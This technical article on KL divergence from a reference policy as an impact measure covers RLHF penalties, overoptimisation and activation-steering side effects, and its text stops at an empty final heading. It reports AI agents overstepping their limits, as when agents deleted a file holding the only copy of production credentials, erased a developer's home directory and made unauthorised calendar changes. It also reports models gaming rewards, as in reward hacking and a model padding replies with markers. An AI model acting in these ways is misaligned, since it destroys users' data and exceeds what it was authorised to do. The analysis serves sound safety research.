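# Divergence from a reference policy as an impact measure

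## Reference policies, KL divergence and side effects

Divergence from a reference policy measures how differently two versions of an AI system behave by comparing the probabilities they give to the same actions. Developers of language models use it to keep training from moving a model too far from a version they already trust. An impact measure scores how much an agent changes the world. Designers cap this score or subtract it from the agent's reward so that the agent can finish a task without disturbing everything around it. The two ideas come from different research traditions, but both hold a system close to some acceptable point of comparison, which raises the question of whether divergence from a reference policy already works as an impact measure.

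### Policies and trajectories

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model writes by drawing one token after another from its policy. When developers connect a model to tools, some of those tokens form commands, which can delete files or send emails.

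A trajectory is the record of every situation and action in one run, in order. If the model only writes text, the trajectory is the prompt plus the model's entire reply, called the completion.

The reference policy is the fixed policy from which divergence is measured. In training, it is most often the model after it has learned to follow instructions, though Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint of the same training run. Some algorithms also limit how far each update moves the policy, but unlike the reference policy, their point of comparison moves during training, so many small updates can take the policy far from where it started.

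### KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes it is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, averaged under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

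Suppose a reference policy $q$ answers some request with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and a new policy $p$ gives each answer half the time. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.5/0.9 for "yes", with logarithm −0.588, and 0.5/0.1 for "no", with logarithm 1.609. Averaged over the new policy's answers, the log ratio is 0.511 nats. In practice, as Lambert describes, training programs estimate this average from samples instead of summing over all possible texts. They sample a text from the new policy and subtract its log probability under the reference policy from its log probability under the new one. The result for a single sample can be negative, as it is for "yes" here, although the true average cannot.

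Swapping the two distributions in the same example gives a different value, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = 0.368$ nats. This asymmetry is one reason why the common phrase "KL distance" is imprecise. A new policy that always answers "yes", and so drops one of the reference policy's two answers, has a divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ of only 0.105 nats. A new policy that sometimes answers "maybe", which the reference policy never does, has infinite divergence, even if it gives that answer very rarely. When the new policy comes first, dropping old behaviour therefore adds little to the divergence, while taking up behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows adds a lot. Training with human feedback normally uses this order.

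A text has many tokens, and the chain rule connects the divergence of the whole to the divergences of the parts. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the two policies' distributions over complete texts $y$ of length $T$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

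*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the rule in this form for language models. The rule holds because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging that sum under $P$ gives the per-token divergences. Some training programs treat an entire completion as one action, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, and others treat each token as an action. By the chain rule, the total divergence is the same either way.

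As an example of this averaging, suppose the "yes" or "no" above is the first of two words. After "yes" the two policies continue identically. After "no" they differ again by the same 0.511 nats. The new policy reaches "no" half the time, so the divergence of the two-word text is 0.511 plus half of 0.511, or 0.766 nats. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that the opening words always come from the distribution written first in the divergence. In the opposite direction, the reference policy supplies them. It reaches "no" only one time in ten, and the total is 0.405 nats.

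Small KL divergences per token add up over a long text. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, so a figure in nats means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or for the whole text.

The rule extends to agents, whose trajectories also contain the environment's replies, such as the output of a command. Both policies act in the same environment, so a given reply to a given history has the same probability under both. The ratio of these probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so replies drop out of the sum and only the agent's choices remain. A command that wipes a disk adds to the divergence according to how much more or less likely the new policy is to issue it. The effect on the disk adds to the divergence only if it leads to situations in which the two policies would again choose differently.

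### Two ways of changing a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers start with a model that has learned to follow instructions. They ask people to pick the better of two answers, and use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how well people would like an answer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is a proxy reward because it only approximates what the designers want. This makes reward hacking possible, where a policy scores well on the proxy reward while doing worse by the true one. Most developers therefore add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward by a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. A KL budget would instead set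 a maximum divergence.

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour at run time, without changing its trained weights, by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used a standard method. They ran the model on prompts that express a behaviour, such as concision, and on prompts that suppress it, and took the difference between the two average activations as a direction. They then added a multiple of that direction at one layer for every token. A larger multiple steers the model more strongly. The steered model is also a policy, and the natural reference policy is the same model without the added vector.

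### Side effects and off-target changes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The reward covers only the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who foresaw this could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and the designer can't list everything the robot might damage. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify serious damage elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues expected such disruptions to be bad on average, because the existing state of a place may well reflect what people want from it.

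Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the agent a limited budget of impact. It is hard to define what counts as change and what to compare it with, and later impact measures such as relative reachability and attainable utility are attempts to do so. Amodei and colleagues also suggested comparing the agent with a policy already known to be safe but not very good at the task, and having the agent improve from there. The reference policy in RLHF nearly fits this description, at least where developers have grounds to call it safe.

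In work on impact measures, a side effect is a change in the world that the task did not call for, such as a broken vase. Steering researchers use the term differently. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) applied it to unwanted changes in a model's outputs and trained against them with a KL penalty. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, defined the side effect of a steering vector as a KL divergence, averaged over the model's next-token predictions after neutral sentences. Ong and colleagues meant changes in behaviours other than the one they steered. They scored 67 behaviours in three models and found a significant effect in 33 to 50% of the pairs they tested. A better name for all of these is "off-target change", meaning a change in a model's behaviour on inputs or traits where nobody intended one. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) use the similar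 term "off-target" KL in *SteerCheck*.

Studies of agents use the phrase in the older sense. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with an explicit list of the changes the user had authorised. Of the runs that reached the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change outside the list. An example would be cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel only one. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked before acting. Excluding those requests, the share was 4.1%. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, found that coding agents completed 95% of their tasks, but completed only 37% without causing a specified harm, such as emptying a file that the user never mentioned. The 37% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work, because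 Chen and colleagues had kept only tasks in which weaker agents caused the harm.

Neither of these experiments altered a model. If we treat each model as its own reference policy, its divergence was zero on every run, yet the side effects still occurred. A model can also change substantially without causing side effects. For example, a vector that makes a model terser can shift its scores on dozens of traits while the model only answers questions and changes no files or calendars. A low off-target change alone is therefore not evidence of few side effects. At most, a limit on divergence could keep a policy from causing many more side effects than its reference policy does.

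### An agent on a company server

Suppose an administrator tells an agent to free space on a company server. In nearly every run, the reference policy clears caches, which are temporary copies that programs can rebuild, and then reports what it did in wording that varies from run to run. Occasionally it deletes backups, which nobody can rebuild if the originals fail.

Further training or steering turns this reference policy into a new policy. The agent might then write all its reports in one fixed style but treat the files as before, or it might keep its reports as varied as they were but delete backups more often. KL divergence measures the size of each change, but only the extra backup deletions matter to the company. If the proxy reward is the amount of space freed, training may well increase those deletions.

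Real agents do this sort of thing. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a directory of five files. Two files were rubbish, and one was an old-looking file that held the only copy of a company's production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted it. How often an agent oversteps depends heavily on the situation. For Claude Code, one of the four, the rate across paired scenarios rose from 0 to 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed a passage spelling out what the user had consented to. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent that erased the developer's data folder and a week of work, freeing 700 GB of disk space.

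There is a fair case that limiting divergence from a reference policy limits side effects. A reference policy that mostly behaves sensibly gives bizarre and destructive plans very low probability, so a new policy that regularly adopts them incurs a large divergence penalty. Participants in online discussions of modern reinforcement learning have suggested this as one possible reason why language models seldom find the wildly unexpected solutions that earlier game-playing systems were known for. They have also pointed out the main difficulty, which is that a KL penalty limits change in the distribution over actions, whereas the goal is to limit change in the distribution over outcomes. For example, a text can read naturally sentence by sentence and still set out a plan that games the reward.

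Amodei and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2016, when they considered penalising an agent's empowerment, which measures in bits how much control its actions give it over what happens next. An agent that can either press or leave alone a button that cuts the power to a million houses has only one bit of empowerment, because it has one choice between two actions. If somebody in the room writes down everything an agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even though its actions have little effect on the world. This argument does not automatically carry over to KL divergence. But KL divergence is also calculated from probabilities, and the probability that an agent presses the button does not show how many houses would lose power.

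## Why RLHF penalises divergence from a reference model

Researchers have given several reasons for the KL penalty in RLHF, few of which have much to do with a model's effects on the world. Before considering them, it helps to work out which policy the penalised objective favours.

### The objective and its optimum

Let $r(x,y)$ be the proxy reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

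$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how many points of reward are subtracted per nat of divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this objective in an early application of RLHF to language models. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model usually scores the finished reply, while the training program applies the penalty at each token.

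To find the best policy, multiply the reference policy's probability for each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\,(\ln\pi^*-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\ln Z)$. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

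$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum as long as $Z$ is finite, but $Z$ is infinite when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on this penalty, Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference". If the reference policy gives a reply zero probability, $\pi^*$ does too, however high the reply's reward.

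Take the agent that frees space on a company server. Suppose its reference policy deletes backups in 1% of runs and clears caches in the rest, and that deleting backups earns 2 more points of proxy reward because it frees more space. The optimum multiplies the odds of deletion by $e^{2/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Runs that delete backups | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.99 |
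| 0.25 | 97% | 4.32 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 4.61 |

The formula does not depend on what the company loses when its backups are deleted. Deletion stays fairly rare at $\beta=1$ only because the reference policy rarely deleted backups and the extra reward for doing so is modest.

### From a penalty to a budget

Each policy in the table also maximises reward under a limit on divergence. For example, the policy at $\beta=0.5$ has the highest reward of any policy with a divergence of at most 0.99 nats. If another policy within that limit had a higher reward, it would also do better on the penalised objective, and $\pi^*$ would not be the optimum. A larger $\beta$ corresponds to a smaller limit.

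The correspondence holds for the optimum, which real training does not reach. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they set a target divergence and had the program adjust $\beta$ during training. The program raised $\beta$ by up to 2% per update when the measured divergence was above the target, and lowered it by up to 2% when the divergence was below. The target was 6 nats when training the model to write vividly descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. The continuations had at most 24 tokens, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token, which allows a large change in what the model writes.

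### Reasons for the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid, keeps the text coherent and on topic, and acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its replies varied.

The first purpose matters because the replies that people compare often come from the reference policy, and the reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy's replies become less like those. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy may write answers longer than anyone wants. A developer can also address the problem directly by asking people to compare the current policy's replies as training proceeds.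 Ziegler and colleagues did this and found that it mattered for summarisation but made little difference to the simpler style tasks.

This purpose relates indirectly to consequences. If the people comparing an agent's runs inspect the server afterwards, the reward model can learn that deleting backups is bad. The KL penalty then helps keep the reward model's scores accurate by keeping the policy near familiar runs. If people read only the agent's final report, the reward model learns nothing about the backups, and the KL penalty cannot supply that information.

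The KL penalty helps keep a model's text coherent, but coherent text can still have bad content. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the writing sensible. When they trained a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, it produced strings of repeated words. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still favoured natural language. People had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote fluent text of that kind and nothing else, however innocent the prompt.

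Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, offer a more ambitious justification that builds on the entropy bonus. Without a penalty, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring reply, or divides its probability among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and consider it a fault even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because a language model should be able to produce a range of texts.

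With the penalty, the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Since maximising $J$ means minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, training amounts to variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior. The same approach works for a strict rule, such as never cursing. If every text with a curse in it gets a weight of 0 and every other text a weight of 1, the posterior is the reference policy's distribution with those texts removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. Training can fail because the target distribution is wrong or because the policy doesn't reach the right one, and Korbak and colleagues argue that this view separates the two failures.

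Critics in an online discussion of this argument replied that a system should usually pick the output that looks best, so a policy with no randomness is often the right goal. They argued that anyone who wants variety should put it into the reward, and that staying close to web text is a stopgap until people can specify what they really want. Others answered that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on complicated questions, in which case staying close to existing data remains an important protection against bad feedback. The discussion also covered models that query a search engine or talk to people while they train. The case for preserving a distribution over texts is weaker for these models because they are making decisions in an environment.

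There are doubts about the theory as well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the equivalence describes where training would end if it converged, so it is only suggestive of what happens in practice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their account did not explain other researchers' finding that reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

Even if the Bayesian account is right, it gives no special protection against side effects. The prior describes which texts the reference policy tends to produce, and the proxy reward supplies the evidence. In the server example, the reward favours deleting backups, so a correct Bayesian update makes the policy more likely to delete them.

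A KL term can also keep learning stable. A training program usually makes several updates from one batch of samples, and those samples become a poor basis for further updates once the policy has moved away from the version that produced them. A KL term used for this purpose measures divergence from that recent version, not from the reference policy. PPO, the learning algorithm that both Ziegler's and Gao's groups used, has an implicit penalty of this kind. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments that start from scratch and so have no reference policy. The experiments used GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, with a penalty on divergence from the policy that had produced the latest samples. When rewards came only at the end of an episode, training without the penalty collapsed and the error rate rose. This kind of term limits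 only how fast the policy changes, so it does not rule out any particular side effect.

### Overoptimisation curves

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy moves further from its reference policy to increase a proxy reward. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

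They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods, but in both the gold reward rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked at a larger divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10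 nats.

These curves support a KL budget, since for a given method and reward model there is a divergence beyond which more optimisation does harm. They give less support to a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, but brought no measurable gain in gold reward. They compared its effect to early stopping and left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning experiments. They also warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. Lambert disagrees in his textbook, where he writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence.

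Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it through over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues therefore advised against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. They added that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and that a tiny, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

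*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the curves depend on the number of human comparisons. A more basic limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledged, is that their gold reward was correct by definition. The experiment therefore could not detect harm that the human labellers would have missed.

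### Training on verifiable rewards

Many developers now train reasoning models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result instead of a reward model estimating how much people would like it. The program might compare a final answer with the known solution or run tests on code. Several of these developers have dropped the KL penalty.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an influential open training system, argues that a penalty for moving away from the starting model serves little purpose when a model has to move far from it to learn to reason at length. The system gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. The developers chose this rule because learned reward models invite reward hacking. The rule is equally reliable however unusual the reasoning, so there is also less need to keep the policy where a reward model is accurate.

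The gains from dropping the penalty can be small. In *AGPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty solved 77.2% of MATH benchmark problems on the first attempt, compared with 76.8% at $\beta=0.0005$ and 76.3% at $\beta=0.001$. The version without the penalty also did best, or tied for best, on the other mathematics tests, but its performance declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

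Developers of agents are abandoning the penalty too. Lambert reports that the team behind GLM-5, a large Chinese model, removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipe for Kimi K3, also a large Chinese model, uses no reference policy. Lambert and his co-authors left the penalty out of TMax, a recipe for command-line agents, because a small penalty lowered the reward, although it made training collapses less severe. Their agents' runs often last more than 20 turns, and by the time training uses a run, the policy may differ from the version that produced it. Developers now tend to guard against this mismatch by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions. As a result, some of the models that can do the most to files and accounts have no KL penalty tying them to a reference policy.

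Other developers keep the penalty, often with a very small coefficient. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends this kind of training to subjects where a learned model has to judge the answers, and uses $\beta=0.01$ to reduce the effect of that model's biases. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. Its model also sometimes satisfied the format requirement with an empty reasoning section, and when the researchers began to reward length, it padded some replies with extra section markers. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a method for long training runs, as evidence that the penalty still helps to prevent overfitting, although ProRL also periodically resets the reference policy.

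A checker removes reward errors only in what it measures. For example, a checker that correctly measures the free space on a server gives full reward to an agent that deleted the backups to free space. Accurate rewards therefore weaken the usual argument for a KL penalty without making side effects less likely.

### Estimating the penalty

Even where developers keep the penalty, their programs may not apply the one in the formula. The usual estimate, the sampled log ratio $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, goes by the name $k_1$. With $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, a popular alternative is

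$$k_3=\rho-1-\ln\rho$$

If the policy gives some probability to everything the reference policy might write, the average of $\rho-1$ under the policy is zero, so $k_3$ has the same average as $k_1$. $k_3$ is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than $k_1$.

A good estimate of the divergence can still make a poor penalty, because training depends on the penalty's gradient, which determines the direction and strength of its effect on the model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) showed that subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the correct gradient on average when the samples come from the current policy. Placing $k_1$ in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty adds only noise, which made training unstable in the paper's experiments. GRPO places $k_3$ in the loss, which was stable but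 gave a biased gradient. Models trained with correct gradients did better, both on the kind of problem they had trained on and on other kinds.

The bias in GRPO makes its penalty far too weak against actions that the reference policy almost never took, which are the actions a developer worried about bizarre behaviour would most want to restrain. Liu and colleagues showed that the correct penalty pushes a sampled token's probability back with strength $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, while GRPO's version uses $1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the reference policy gave it 0.001, the correct strength is 6.2 and GRPO's is 0.998. GRPO's strength can never exceed 1, however small the token's probability under the reference policy.

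### KL divergence and forgetting

A policy can stay fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor* (2025; ICLR 2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, with no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning runs. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

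To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a smaller experiment that they could repeat many times. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many policies could score perfectly. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

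A quadratic curve based on the KL divergence between the original and the retrained network, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in this loss, and points from both training methods fell on the same curve. This figure is for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the original network first. The reverse order, which RLHF uses, explained 93%. The size of the change in the network's weights explained between 34% and 58%, and the change in its activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation, and Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

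They also tested the explanation by changing the divergence directly. For the digit task, they could calculate which set of correct labels would move the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage did not come from reinforcement learning as such. A comparison of four training methods on the science questions suggested that it comes from training on the model's own answers. Methods that did this moved the model less than methods that used somebody else's answers, whether or not they also learned from mistakes. A model that samples its own answers and learns from the correct ones shifts probability among things it was already likely to write. In the simplest case, this is the same operation as removing the cursing texts in Korbak and colleagues' example. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, for rewards of 0 or 1 and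 under simplifying assumptions, that such training ends at the perfectly scoring policy with the smallest KL divergence from its starting point.

This is good evidence that KL divergence tracks off-target change. A developer can measure it on the new task alone and learn something about skills the training did not target, without having to list those skills in advance. The evidence comes from small and medium-sized models, and Shenfeld and colleagues do not know how a shift on one task damages performance on another. Their benchmarks also measure abilities, such as answering questions or writing working functions, so an agent could score as well as before and still delete backups more often.

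## KL divergence as a side-effect budget in activation steering

Activation steering researchers use KL divergence to measure off-target change, mostly so that they can compare steering vectors fairly. A vector may change a behaviour strongly only because it disturbs the whole model strongly. Researchers therefore give every vector the same KL budget on unrelated text and see which one changes the behaviour most.

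### Measuring a vector's side effect

Suppose a researcher has several candidate vectors for making a model more truthful. Steering replaces the activation $h$ at some layer with $h+cv$, where $v$ is the vector and $c$ its strength. The researcher collects a set $N$ of neutral prompts that have nothing to do with truthfulness, runs the model on them with and without the vector, and averages the divergence between the two sets of predictions:

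$$\kappa(c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim N}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{cv}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

A stronger push generally gives a larger $\kappa$, so the researcher can adjust $c$ for each vector until they all have the same $\kappa$, and only then measure truthfulness. Because the researcher sets $c$ using only the neutral prompts, they can't choose a strength to improve a particular vector's truthfulness results.

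Sadeghi and Becker measured the divergence on 200 neutral sentences, comparing predictions only for the token after each sentence. Their budgets ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats, depending on the model and whether they were steering truthfulness or sentiment. They set each budget by applying a standard steering vector, the difference between two average activations, at moderate strength and recording the divergence. The budget therefore reflects the effect of a typical intervention rather than a judgement about how much off-target change is acceptable.

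Luo and colleagues chose a larger budget. For each vector, they searched for a strength that gave a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 nats over 16 tokens. It is unclear from their formula whether this is a total or an average per token. A total of 0.1 nats would be about 0.006 nats per token, a few times Sadeghi and Becker's budgets. An average of 0.1 nats per token would be 36 to 77 times those budgets.

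### The Fisher approximation

A simpler procedure would give all vectors the same length. The trouble is that two vectors of equal length can disturb a model's output by very different amounts. For small strengths, the divergence is approximately

$$\kappa\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^{\top}Fv$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the activation in each direction. The formula comes from expanding the divergence around $c=0$. The divergence is zero there and can never be negative, so $c=0$ is a minimum and the slope is zero. The first remaining term is quadratic, and $F$ gives its curvature.

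Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, explain what this curvature measures for vectors added just before the model's last layer. That layer turns the activation into a score for each token, and the scores determine the probabilities. $v^{\top}Fv$ is the variance of the score changes that the vector causes, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities. If a vector raises every score equally, the variance is zero and there is no divergence, however long the vector is, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

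Suppose the model is choosing between two words and a vector raises the score of one by 0.5. The divergence is about 0.03 nats if the words were equally likely, but only about 0.001 nats if the model was already 99% sure of one. The same vector has a much larger effect when the model is undecided, so one that causes little divergence on neutral text can still change which word the model picks when the choice is close.

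Sadeghi and Becker measured steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length. A push of 10% suited two of their three models, but in the third, Gemma-3-12B, it produced a divergence about 100 times too large, so they reduced the push to 1%.

Luo and colleagues use the approximation to work out what equal divergence leaves free to vary. Let $s$ be a score for some behaviour and $\nabla s$ the direction in which a small movement of the activation raises it fastest. A push of strength $c$ changes the score by about $c\,v^{\top}\nabla s$. Solving the first formula for $c$ and substituting gives

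$$\Delta s\approx\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v^{\top}\nabla s}{\sqrt{v^{\top}Fv}}$$

Fixing $\kappa$ lets a researcher compare vectors by the fraction alone, which measures how much each vector changes the behaviour for a given disturbance of the output.

In this formula, the change in behaviour is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so a budget 100 times smaller still allows a tenth of the change. This applies to any behaviour $s$, including one that nobody meant to alter. As long as the approximation holds, tightening the budget shrinks the wanted and unwanted effects of a given vector in the same proportion, so a developer who wants a better ratio between them has to find a different vector.

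The approximation is less accurate for stronger steering. If the vector in the two-word example raises the score of one of two equally likely words by 3 instead of 0.5, the formula gives 1.13 nats, but the true divergence is 0.86. Luo and colleagues found that the quadratic law for $\kappa$ held in their tests, but that the change in behaviour per unit of $\sqrt{\kappa}$ varied with steering strength. They therefore warn against using results at one budget to predict results at another.

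### Comparing vectors at equal divergence

Comparing vectors at equal KL divergence has revealed differences that an unmatched comparison could have missed. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous range of vectors, with the one that best detects a concept near one end and the standard difference vector at the other. At equal divergence, the best detector of truthfulness shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference vector did. The most effective vectors stayed on the same side of the range when Sadeghi and Becker varied the budget from a quarter to four times its original value, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact budget.

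Luo and colleagues used the method to check whether a vector's effect was specific to it. They steered a 14-billion-parameter model away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever they believe, and compared the intended vector with 320 random ones at the same divergence. None of the random vectors matched the intended vector's effect, and reversing the intended vector reversed that effect almost exactly. But the random vectors produced 26.5% of the effect on average, so some of what looks like successful steering may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

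Sadeghi and Becker caution that their budget limits divergence only on neutral text, and that vectors with equal divergence there may disrupt behaviour on a task to different degrees.

One of their experiments illustrates this. They used a vector to steer three models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions. On questions that a model had answered wrongly, and inconsistently when asked repeatedly, the vector raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random vector with the same divergence on neutral sentences raised them by only 7, 9 and 1 points. On questions that the models had answered correctly, where abstaining is an unwanted change, the intended vector raised abstentions by 7, 3 and 1 points.

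A vector can also stay within its budget and fail in a way that neutral prompts would never reveal. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, writing one prompt for each fact in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. With both models and both scoring methods they used, the vector improved the score for correcting a mistaken user. In three of these four combinations it also lowered the score with users who were right, as if it made the model contradict users regardless of the facts. The evidence is mixed, because human raters who judged the models' written answers did not find that either model did worse with users who were right.

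A similar problem arises with agents. If the agent on the company server is running with a steering vector, a developer can measure its divergence on encyclopedia sentences to any precision without learning whether it now deletes backups more often, because those sentences don't involve a choice between deleting backups and deleting caches.

### Which policy comes first

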